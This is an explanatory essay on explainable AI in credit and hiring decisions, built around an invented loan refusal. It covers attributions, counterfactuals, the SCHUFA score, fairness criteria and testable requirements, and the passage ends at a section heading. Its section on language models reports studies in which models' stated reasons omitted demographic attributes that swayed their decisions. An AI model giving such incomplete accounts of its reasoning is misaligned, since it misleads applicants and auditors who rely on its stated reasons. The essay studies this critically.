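# Building fairness, accountability and power into the design of explainable AI

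## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and who is involved

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for telling people why an automated system made a particular decision or prediction. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. The need for explanations became pressing when lenders, employers and hospitals began to use models whose workings even their makers cannot follow. Many people also want explanations to expose unfair treatment, make organisations answer for their decisions, and give some power to the people affected, but an explanation can be accurate without doing any of these things.

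Consumer credit is a good example of how automated decisions work. A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to repay a loan or pay a bill. SCHUFA, the largest German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people and receives some 340,000 enquiries a day from firms assessing customers, according to Hartmann (2026) in *Schufa*. These firms include banks deciding whether to lend and mobile phone companies deciding whether to offer a contract.

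The score comes from a model, which is a rule for combining facts about a person into a number. Developers usually get the rule by running a learning algorithm over records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid, until the rule's outputs fit the records. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose the threshold for approval, and there may be further business rules, such as a blacklist.

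Take an invented lender with a very simple model. With money in thousands of euros, it computes

score = income − 2 × debt + 2 × years at current address

and approves anyone who reaches 40. Ana has an income of 36, debts of 4 and two years at her address. Her score is 36 − 8 + 4 = 32, so the lender refuses her.

Anyone can check that by hand, but nobody can do the same for a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, or for a deep neural network. This is partly because of their size and partly because their inputs interact. In Ana's formula, a year at the same address adds two points for every applicant. In a complex model, its effect may depend on her debt, her income and fifty other things at once, so no statement like "your address counted for this much" is simply true of the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026)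 attributes both the predictive power and the opacity of such models to their ability to find patterns that involve many inputs together.

### The parties

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sorted the people who call for explanations into five classes by role: developers, deployers, regulators, users such as a loan officer, and affected parties such as Ana, who was refused a loan. They then reviewed what each class wants.

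The developer builds the model and wants to find its faults. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the lender. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act ties this role to using a system under one's own authority, so a lender is a deployer whether it wrote its formula or bought it from a software firm. Deployers tend to ask whether the system helps with decisions and saves money, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), while the people affected may want to know whether it discriminates.

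The front-line operator is the loan officer who sees "32" on a screen and sits across the desk from Ana. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes operators as people who know their field well but understand the technology poorly, and who need something they can use quickly in the case before them. Ana is the decision subject. She may know little about lending or models, and she has the most at stake. She might want recourse, a way to get a better decision next time, or contestability, a way to show that this decision was wrong and have it reversed. Regulators, and the auditors who do similar work, care less about Ana's case than about whether the lender treats applicants in general as the rules require.

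These wants call for different explanations. A developer or an auditor mostly needs a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves across many cases. Ana and the loan officer need a local one, about her case. Existing methods have not met these needs very well. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that researchers often developed their methods with no particular use in mind, or mainly to help developers inspect models.

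### Two ways to explain the refusal

A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the output compared with a baseline, usually the average applicant. At this lender, the average applicant has an income of 40, debts of 3 and six years at one address, which gives a score of 46. Ana scored 14 points lower. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change the decision. Ana missed the threshold by 8 points, and any one of three changes would have closed that gap.

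| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Points per unit | Attribution | Change that would have brought approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 40 | +1 | −4 | 8 more |
| Debt | 4 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 less |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | +2 | −8 | 4 more |
| Score | 32 | 46 | | −14 | |

The attributions are easy here because the formula only adds things up. For other models the best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It computes the share of input j as

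φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the score one would expect knowing only the inputs in S. In words: reveal Ana's details one at a time, note how far the expected score moves when j appears, and average over every possible order. If the inputs are independent of one another, the order makes no difference for Ana. The expected score starts at 46, drops to 38 with her address, to 34 with her income and to 32 with her debt.

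When inputs interact, the points attributed to each depend on the order in which they are entered. Suppose the lender deducted 6 more points from anyone who has both debts above 3 and fewer than three years at one address. If we start with the average applicant's form and fill in Ana's details one by one, the whole penalty appears when we enter the second of these two details, whether that is her debt or her address. Averaging over the two orders attributes 3 points to each. That is a reasonable convention, but the model contains no separate 3-point deduction for either.

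The two kinds of explanation can also leave quite different impressions of the same refusal. The attribution gives debt the smallest share of the blame, yet clearing it would have been enough to change the decision. Both can be true because the attribution compares Ana with an average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the threshold. The counterfactual is often more usable for someone in her position. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who receives a list of the top 100 features, when an extra $200 of income would have changed the outcome. But counterfactuals also reveal how the lender makes decisions, which Ana may welcome but the lender may not. Martens and colleagues note that "if your income were higher than $3,000" discloses the bank's cut-off. From Ana's three figures (8, 4 and 4), a careful reader could work out that this lender weighs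 a unit of debt or a year at an address twice as heavily as a unit of income.

Neither kind of explanation shows whether Ana is a bad risk. Explanations of a model answer the question "Why did the system deny me credit", not "why am I not credit-worthy", as Martens and colleagues word them. The eight points for the address are part of the formula, and they don't show that moving house made Ana any less likely to repay.

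### Models that people can read, and models that they have to probe

Ana's lender could print its formula. For a complex model, the usual approach is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method probes the finished model and computes an account of it. SHAP can work this way. So can LIME, another common method, which fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. Because the explanation method is separate from the model, its explanation can differ from what the model does. Fidelity is how closely the two match. An explanation with poor fidelity might cite Ana's "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Martens and colleagues also warn that approximate SHAP, run twice on the same case with different random seeds, can return two different sets of important features.

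A directly readable model avoids this problem, because the explanation and the model are the same thing. Germany has been trying one at national scale since March 2026. SCHUFA says the new score adds up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. The earlier score used around 100 criteria, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. One of the twelve, time at the current address, is very close to Ana's address term. It gives 0 points for up to seven months and the maximum of 94 for 20 years or more. SCHUFA's statistical reason is that people who have lived somewhere only briefly run into payment difficulties more often.

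This makes the score easier to read, but two large gaps remain. One is that a person may be reading a different score from the one a company used. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also runs other models, some more complex than the readable one, including a separate score for mortgages. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores invisible. SCHUFA said that only around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores had moved to the new one, and that it expected about 50 percent of all customers to be using it by the end of 2026.

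The other gap is that a points table shows how much a factor such as an address counts towards a score, but even a more readable table would not help decide whether it should count. Between March and May 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from advice centres. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) includes people who could not tell which factors had moved their score, and one who asked what their flat had to do with their finances. The federation chose striking cases and says they do not show how common such complaints are, but the question about the flat is still a good one.

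### Protected attributes, proxies and fair outcomes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law or ethics forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. Ana's lender asks about none of them, but another input may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected attribute without naming it.

The German SCHUFA score, for example, includes a proxy for age. According to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that the score does not use age, origin, sex or name. But it does use the age of a person's oldest bank contract, which is worth up to 69 points, and SCHUFA awards all 69 only when the contract is at least 20 years old. No 22-year-old has held an overdraft or a credit card for that long. One 22-year-old in the vzbv collection complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risk factors. Removing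 proxies is more contentious than removing a box marked "sex" because a proxy can still be a good predictor of repayment.

One can also judge fairness by who gets the loans, leaving the inputs aside. Two criteria are common. Statistical parity (equal approval rates) requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equalised odds (equal error rates) requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds for people who would not repay.

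Both sound fair, but they can conflict. Suppose 80 in 100 applicants from one group would repay, and 50 in 100 from another. A lender approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not, so its error rates are the same in both groups. It approves 76 in 100 applicants from the first group and 55 in 100 from the second. The only way to equalise approvals as well is to approve good and bad payers at the same rate, using a score that carries no information about repayment. Popoola and Sheppard set out the general result that, when groups differ in their underlying rates, statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration (roughly, that a given score means the same risk in every group) cannot all hold. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refuses, such as Ana, would have repaid, so it can only estimate its errors for them.

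Someone has to choose between these criteria, because statistics can't determine which one is right. The criteria have the major advantage of being testable, since a lender can compute them and find that its decisions don't meet them.

### What turns a value into a requirement

Software teams work from requirements, which state what a system must do and are precise enough to test. "Explanations shall be fair" is not precise enough, because two careful testers could read it correctly and still disagree about Ana's refusal letter. One could pass the letter because every figure is correct, while the other could fail it because its advice amounts to staying put for four years.

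*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a general template in which the system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a stated thing. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, add the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. They identify ten properties of good requirements from a literature review, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners, which they acknowledge is limited evidence. The most important property here is verifiability, the existence of objective criteria or tests for whether a system satisfies the requirement, which rules out words like "appropriate" and "intuitive". They give an example of a poor requirement, drafted with the help of a language model, for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which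 parts were hard, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would check that the requirement had been met.

Working engineers also find this difficult. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at the lorry maker Daimler Truck, participants were unsure how to make explainability requirements measurable. When they wrote these requirements in structured prose, they often overlapped with those for transparency, fairness and accountability.

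For Ana's lender, a testable version might read: "For each input, every refusal letter shall state the smallest change that would have brought the applicant to 40, and recomputing the score with that change shall give at least 40." An engineer could run that test on every letter the lender has sent. Ana's letter, which tells her to earn 22 percent more, clear all her debt or wait four years, passes. The tester has no grounds to object because the requirement doesn't define which changes are achievable, or for whom. Obaidi and colleagues encountered the same limit. The practitioners in their survey ranked correctness among the most important properties of a requirement, but the guideline leaves it out because wording alone cannot show whether a requirement meets someone's actual need.

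## Where value judgements enter the design of an explanation

One view is that an explanation only has to be accurate. Ana's score follows from the lender's formula, so an account of her refusal either matches the formula or does not. On this view, anyone who dislikes the formula should take that up with the lender. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) provides terms for this position. It separates fidelity, which it calls faithfulness, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that researchers often confuse the two. Fidelity can reasonably be called a neutral standard, because two people who disagree about lending could run the same check and get the same answer.

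Many different explanations of one refusal can pass the check, so somebody has to choose among them. As Dhar and colleagues argue, explaining involves decisions about whose understanding matters. Ana's lender has to decide whom to compare her with, which true reasons to give her, how far to simplify them and how to judge the result.

### The comparison group

For a formula that only adds things up, each input's attribution is

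attribution = points per unit × (Ana's figure − comparison figure)

The attributions add up to the difference between Ana's score and the comparison score, whichever comparison the lender chooses. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) discusses this property, called completeness, as one of the conditions that designers of such methods present as plainly desirable.

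The attributions so far compared Ana with the average applicant. The lender could just as well compare her with other applicants who move often, who average an income of 38, debts of 3 and two years at one address. Or it could compare her with people who only just get a loan, who average, say, an income of 43, debts of 4 and three years at one address.

| Ana compared with | Their average score | Income | Debt | Address | Total |
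|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 46 | −4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Applicants who move often | 36 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Applicants who only just pass | 41 | −7 | 0 | −2 | −9 |

When Ana is compared with other frequent movers, the address contributes nothing to the difference in scores. The largest reason for her refusal disappears from the explanation, although every number in the row is correct. The row does explain why Ana did worse than people in her position, which is a sensible question. But the average frequent mover scores 36 and would also be refused, and the address accounts for 8 of the 10 points between that group and the average applicant. A lender that would rather not defend its address rule has good reason to prefer this comparison, and Ana might never find out that she had something to complain about.

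US credit rules require lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but leave a similar choice open. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official interpretation of the rules suggests comparing an applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Ana's main reason would be her address under one method and her income under the other. It is unclear whether firms use either method.

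Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One proposed solution is to use the narrowest group for which adequate statistics exist. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that someone still has to decide what counts as adequate. The proposal also shrinks Ana's attributions, because the members of a narrower group resemble her more closely. If she is compared only with people who share her income, debts and address history, the explanation contains no reasons for her refusal.

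All three rows have full fidelity, so fidelity is no basis for choosing between them. It could support a requirement that the letter name the comparison group, and that requirement would be worth having. A reader who sees "compared with other people who move often" may well ask about everyone else, but the lender would still have chosen which row she sees.

### Which true reasons to give

Counterfactuals seem to avoid this problem, because they compare Ana with the threshold rather than with other people. But she has three of them (earn 8 more, clear debts of 4, or stay put for 4 more years), and a model with a hundred inputs could have far too many to list. Most methods therefore look for the closest alternative that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which much later work follows, recommends changing values as little as possible,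 but acknowledges that a diverse set of counterfactuals is often more informative and that the right measure of distance depends on the case. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one family of them.

Deciding which change is smallest requires weighing euros against years. A common method is to divide each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants. If the spread is 10 for income, 2 for debts and 4 for years, Ana's changes measure 0.8, 2 and 1, so the advice in the letter is to earn more. If a different set of applicants has spreads of 5, 4 and 3, the changes measure 1.6, 1 and 1.3, so the advice is to clear her debts, although nothing about Ana is different. Barocas and colleagues argue that the sensible measure is how much money, effort or time a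 change would take, and that this varies from person to person.

The advice also assumes Ana can change one thing without changing anything else. Suppose she takes a job in another city that pays 8 more. Her income rises to 44, but her years at her address fall to zero, and her score is 44 − 8 + 0 = 36. She has followed the advice and the lender refuses her again. If the letter mentioned only income, she had no way to know that moving would count against her. If she instead stays at her address for two years and gets a rise of 4, she reaches 40 − 8 + 8 = 40 with half of each recommended change. By then the lender may have retrained its model, which is why some scholars want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise.

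The lender decides which of the three Ana hears about, and Barocas and colleagues regard this as a new power that decision-makers gain when they give explanations. A lender that offers several interest rates, for example, could tell her how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most, and she might think it is the only rate on offer. The lender can also choose whether to tell her about the factor that is easiest to change or the one that counted most against her. If the factor that counted most is one that nobody can change, an applicant who hears only about her debts may wrongly believe that she controlled the outcome.

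Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about Ana's health, family and plans to choose a good explanation for her, so respecting her autonomy would mean intruding on her privacy. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also think it is worth exploring whether lenders should have a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, as a lawyer does for a client.

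These reasons all concern Ana's own figures, but there are many other true reasons. Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Three kinds of explanation link Nora's features to the outcome: correlations, causes and counterfactuals, and comparisons with similar cases. Three more concern the system's design: its mathematics (such as what it optimises), how it represents people (which features somebody chose to measure, and how) and its training data. For Ana, the design explanations would include the decision to count years at an address. A method that only tests how inputs affect the score will never give that decision as a reason, however faithful it is.

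Kasirzadeh then relates these reasons to the values behind them and to the stakeholders who might challenge them, including ethicists and social scientists as well as developers and users. The framework is useful for finding value judgements, but it doesn't include a method for settling them. Its claim that a true explanation can be a bad one also needs qualifying. If the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman, that explanation is true and easy to understand, and Kasirzadeh is right that she should not accept it as a justification. But as an account of what happened, it may be the most valuable explanation she could receive, because it gives her grounds to challenge the decision. A designer who screened out such explanations as unacceptable would protect the employer by withholding those grounds from her.

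### How much to simplify

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Fidelity is more useful here, because one can measure the loss. In the earlier variant, the lender deducts 6 more points from anyone with debts above 3 and fewer than three years at one address, so Ana's score falls to 26. The attributions split the 6 points evenly between debt and address. They become income −4, debt −5 and address −11, which correctly add up to the 20 points between her and the average applicant. An average address history would give her back 14 points, because it would also remove the extra deduction, and she would reach the 40 needed for the loan. But a reader of the attributions would conclude that it would give her back only 11 points and leave her at 37, without the loan.

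Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that additive attributions suit models whose inputs act separately, but can badly mislead people when inputs interact. Designers like them because they are mathematically tidy and because a column of numbers that adds up looks easy to understand. Hancox-Li and Kumar ask "Desirable to whom?" when a designer calls such a property desirable.

Even a fidelity score meant to show how much simplification is too much can depend on the choice of comparison group. A common formal measure of faithfulness replaces some of Ana's figures with baseline figures and checks how closely the change in her score tracks the sum of the attributions. Someone has to choose the comparison group that supplies the baseline, so the test is not neutral. The measure also favours attributions that add up.

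Designers must also decide what an explanation should be faithful to. Suppose that people who have moved recently also tend to earn less. If the explanation method lowers its estimate of Ana's income because she has spent only two years at her address, then her time there takes some of the blame that would otherwise fall on her income. The designers of SHAP describe attributions that ignore such correlations as "true to the model" and attributions that use them as "true to the data". They recommend ignoring the correlations in most applications, partly because of a test in which loan applicants could change one input at a time. Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that real applicants can seldom change one input without changing others.

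The choice between attributions that are true to the model and attributions that are true to the data matters a great deal for discrimination. An attribution that is true to the model assigns exactly zero to any input the model doesn't use. If a lender never asks about sex, sex can't appear in such an explanation, however closely the other inputs track it. An attribution that is true to the data can give sex a share. Both are faithful, but a lender whose other inputs act as proxies for sex would have an obvious reason to prefer the first kind, because it leaves sex out of the explanation.

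Hancox-Li and Kumar base their critique on feminist epistemology. Philosophers in this tradition argue that what people know depends partly on their social position, so a claim to neutrality usually hides somebody's standpoint. They still hold that some accounts are less false than others, so they are not relativists. Hancox-Li and Kumar infer that people subject to automated decisions should help design the explanations, because they may notice harms that designers miss. They also conclude that researchers should test methods on particular users with real problems and be wary of universal benchmarks.

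These proposals are reasonable, but the paper argues for them without testing them. It also suggests charts that prevent the obvious reading and allow several interpretations. Such charts might make an overconfident data scientist more cautious, but a deliberately ambiguous refusal letter would leave an applicant worse off. If anything, this supports the paper's view that no format suits everybody.

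### What counts as a good explanation

Developers who have several explanation methods to choose from need some way to rank them. Nauta and colleagues, in their review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), warn against a common shortcut, which is to show a few examples that look reasonable. They examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each proposed a new method. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, who trace the field's habits to who holds power in it, draw two figures from that review. A third of the papers had no rigorous evaluation, whether by measurement or by user study. Of the 181 papers with some quantitative evaluation, about a third used plausibility, which made it the most popular of twelve criteria. (The exact count is 62 in that paper and 68 in an earlier one by Jin.)

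The figures are old, but the practice continues. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have, because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Stumpf complains in *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?* that many studies never test explanations on people.

A typical plausibility score measures the overlap between the part of an image that an explanation method highlights and the part that an expert marked as important. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises this approach because the expert's prior knowledge is independent of the model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) explains that choosing the explanation method people find most convincing tends to give a model's mistakes better-looking reasons. A model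 that was wrong in 12 cases out of 100 still makes the same 12 mistakes, because the model itself hasn't changed. Loan officers at Ana's lender might well find "low income and high debts" more convincing than "moved recently", and their ratings would then favour the comparison with frequent movers for reasons unrelated to the formula.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows why this can't improve decisions much. Suppose a doctor is right 82 percent of the time, a model is right 88 percent of the time, and the doctor accepts nine in ten of the model's answers whether or not they are right. Together they are right in 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 82 = 87.4 percent of cases. This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed 88, and more persuasive explanations only push it towards 88. Now suppose the doctor accepts nine in ten of the right answers but only three in ten of the wrong ones,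 and is equally accurate alone on both. Together they would be right in about 93 percent of cases. Explanations therefore help if they look less plausible when the model is wrong. In one brain-tumour task, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 common explanation methods.

The paper concedes that plausible explanations are easier to understand, but an implausible one can be just as clear. If a heat map's caption states that the model recognised a bee partly by the flower, everyone understands the explanation, and the developer learns about a fault.

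Choosing explanations for their fidelity avoids rewarding persuasion, but it doesn't guarantee that they will help anyone. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada read up to 25 brain scans each and judged whether the tumour was a grade IV glioblastoma or a lower-grade tumour. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing a coloured map of the regions that mattered to the model. The researchers had picked the mapping method out of 16 because it was the most faithful to the model.

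The doctors were right 82.5 percent of the time alone and 87.7 percent of the time with the model's answer. Adding the map raised their accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant improvement. They also did not significantly outperform the model, which scored 88 percent by itself.

*Making Power Explicable in AI* interprets the gain from the model's answers as over-reliance. All 44 changes of mind at that stage went to the model's answer, and 8 of them replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. This is some evidence of over-reliance, but it is weaker than it sounds because there were only two possible answers. A doctor who already agrees with the model has little reason to switch, so nearly any switch will be towards the model. The doctors were also somewhat selective. By the study's counts, they switched in 36 of the 94 disagreements where the model was right (38 percent) and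 in 8 of the 50 where it was wrong (16 percent).

The maps did little to improve that judgement. After seeing them, the doctors changed 13 answers, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. One doctor called the maps "just pretty", and others could not tell why the model had highlighted particular spots. They wanted an explanation in words of what the coloured area showed and why it mattered. Because everyone saw the map last, the doctors may just have been reluctant to revise an answer again. But the study suggests that a faithful explanation can still omit what its reader needs to catch a mistake.

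Several explanations of the same model can have high fidelity. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites experiments in which researchers produced explanations that all scored well on fidelity but differed in how fair they made the model look. A lender could search through such explanations, send Ana the one that makes its model look fairest and truthfully report a high fidelity score.

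## Whether explanations make decisions fairer

A lender can search for the explanation that makes its model look fairest without changing any of the model's decisions. Yet much of the research literature presents explanations as a way to make decisions fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles published since 2016 and groups their statements on the subject into seven claims, each of which has at least one serious weakness.

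| Explanations are said to | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, so the claim is too vague to test |
| let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion | A low weight on a protected attribute doesn't show that it does |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on which group differences one already considers unjust |
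| let people reduce a model's unfairness | Ignoring a protected attribute can harm the group it should protect |
| inform people's judgement of a system's fairness | Whoever produces the explanation can choose a misleading one |
| make people perceive a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair |
| let people apply their own sense of fairness to decisions | Common explanations don't give them the information they need |

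The literature contains three specific claims about explanations: that they reveal unfair decisions, that they make people feel fairly treated, and that they lead people who use a model's advice to decide more fairly. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others. Ana's letter might show her that the address rule lowered her score by 8 points and leave her angrier than before, or it might satisfy her while the lender keeps refusing people for the same bad reason.

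### Revealing unfair decisions

A common check for discrimination is to look at how much weight a model gives to a protected attribute. Approval rates can still differ between groups when that weight is low, and Ana's lender shows why. Deck and colleagues found that some researchers nevertheless treat a low weight as a guarantee of equal approval rates.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants are women and half are men. Both groups have an average income of 40 and average debts of 3, but the women have lived at their address for an average of four years and the men for eight. The women's average score is 40 − 6 + 8 = 42, and the men's is 40 − 6 + 16 = 50. An attribution that accurately reflects the model attributes the entire 8-point gap to time at the address and none of it to sex.

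Now suppose that the women repay as reliably as the men, even though they move more often. The lender could close the gap by adding 8 points to every woman's score. The two groups' scores would then match their equal repayment records. But the check would flag the corrected formula because sex has a large weight in it, even though it would pass the original formula.

Deck and colleagues give a more realistic example. Wealthier students can pay for coaching and retake a standardised test, so the same score may predict different things about students from different groups. A model that knows the group can allow for this. Whether it should is a moral question, and they criticise many articles for treating any use of a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason. Checking an explanation for protected attributes is also easy to cheat. They cite Dimanov and colleagues (2020), who altered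 models so that protected attributes looked less important while the outcomes became less fair.

Anyone who knows which group each applicant belongs to can check whether approval rates are equal by counting approvals, without an explanation. An explanation is more useful for finding the source of a gap, which at this lender is the address rule. But readers have to know that the address is a proxy to see what is wrong with the rule.

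Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice proxies. Their 350 participants in the United States predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with the help of a model's prediction. The loans were real, but the researchers had to invent a gender for each applicant because US lenders may not take gender into account (which also rules out the 8-point correction above). They assigned genders so that women repaid late more often than men. One version of the model used gender, and the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges as the proxy for gender.

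Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Some participants saw only these predictions, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

When the chart showed gender, it lowered participants' rating of the model's fairness by 0.89 on a five-point scale and raised the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model by 33 percentage points. When the chart showed the university instead, neither measure changed significantly. Some participants took the bars as information about the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

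The researchers then told all participants that the model had failed a US rule of thumb, under which the approval rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the other group. They also told some participants which colleges mostly women attend. Among people who had the university charts, the first disclosure lowered the fairness rating by 0.43, and both together lowered it by 0.66. A count of outcomes and a statistic about the proxy exposed the bias, and a feature attribution contains neither. A lender that wants its explanations to reveal indirect discrimination has to require both separately.

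### When a language model states its own reasons

Employers and lenders can now use a language model, a system trained to produce text, to read an application, recommend a decision and write the reasons for it. Reasons in ordinary sentences might seem more likely than a bar chart to reveal bias.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models from 2025 on three simulated tasks: screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila", and compared the decisions. If the attribute made no difference, decisions should change about equally often in each direction. The researchers counted a bias as unstated if decisions changed significantly more often in one direction and the model cited the attribute as a reason in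 no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed. Even a remark that the attribute was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

In hiring, five of the seven models showed unstated preferences for women, and five showed unstated preferences for applicants whose names or other details suggested that they were Black. The effects ranged from about 3 to 5 percentage points. An auditor who looked only for bias against these groups would have missed these preferences.

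One example from the loan results adds a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 pairs of applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model described a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. An applicant who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

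Stated reasons still have some value despite these results. The models often cited the attribute that moved their decisions, and the researchers excluded those cases by design. The effects are also small, and for about a third of the detected biases the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. Not every preference is unfair, either. One model favoured applicants who spoke more Spanish, which could be sensible for some jobs. But if a model only sometimes states the attribute that influenced its decision, a reader can't treat an omission as evidence that the attribute played no part.

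According to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), language models that screen job applicants can infer demographic characteristics from proxies such as a college affiliation, and the resulting bias doesn't show in their written reasoning. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in artificial tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details to the task. The researchers had more success when they neutralised patterns in the models' internal computations that tracked race and gender, which usually brought the bias below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent.

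Engineers should test a system's decisions by changing applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, instead of relying on the reasons it gives. Ana's lender could set a requirement that an engineer can check without reading any explanations: "When two applications differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's sex, the system shall approve both versions at the same rate, within one percentage point."

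### Feeling fairly treated

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes earlier research in which people rated decisions as fairer when they received clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Explanations also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

The wider evidence is less consistent. Deck and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people feel better informed, but findings are mostly inconclusive on whether people then see the process or the result as fairer. Following Lee and colleagues (2019), they suggest that explanations can have opposite effects, because giving people reasons is considerate but the reasons may reveal something they object to. For example, Ana may appreciate the letter but still resent losing points for having moved.

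Perceived fairness can also differ from actual fairness because people respond to things that have little to do with how the system treats different groups, such as whether they got the decision they wanted and whether it came with an explanation. In research by Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022), which Deck and colleagues discuss, people tended to consider unfavourable decisions unfair whatever the explanation. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no information about the system could produce similar levels of trust to real ones. Angerschmid and colleagues (2022) found that explanations could raise perceived fairness even when the scenario had presented the model as unfair.

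People's beliefs about why groups differ also matter. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88 percent of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78 percent. Participants then rated three possible final systems: one that was 88 percent accurate for both races, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that was 88 percent accurate for Race A and 78 percent for Race B.

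When participants saw no difference between the separate models, or had no information about them, they preferred equal accuracy. When they did see a difference, they often considered it fairer to preserve it. This is striking because the system with 88 percent for both races would have helped patients of Race B without hurting anyone else. The researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so other people might answer differently. They also didn't test explanations directly, but their results suggest how an explanation could make a disparity more acceptable. For example, the explanation "People who move often are harder to lend to" gives a cause for the gap between men and women at Ana's lender, and readers who accept it may stop asking whether the gap is justified.

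"Applicants shall rate our decisions as fair" would therefore be a poor requirement. The lender could meet it by approving more people or by adding a few empty sentences to each letter. Applicants who feel fairly treated may also be less inclined to appeal. Deck and colleagues propose a better aim, that people should perceive a system as fair if, and only if, it is fair. A lender could test for this by showing volunteers explanations from its model and from a deliberately biased copy, and checking that they rate the biased copy as less fair. The university charts in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues would probably fail this test, because they did not make participants more suspicious of a biased model.

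### Deciding more fairly

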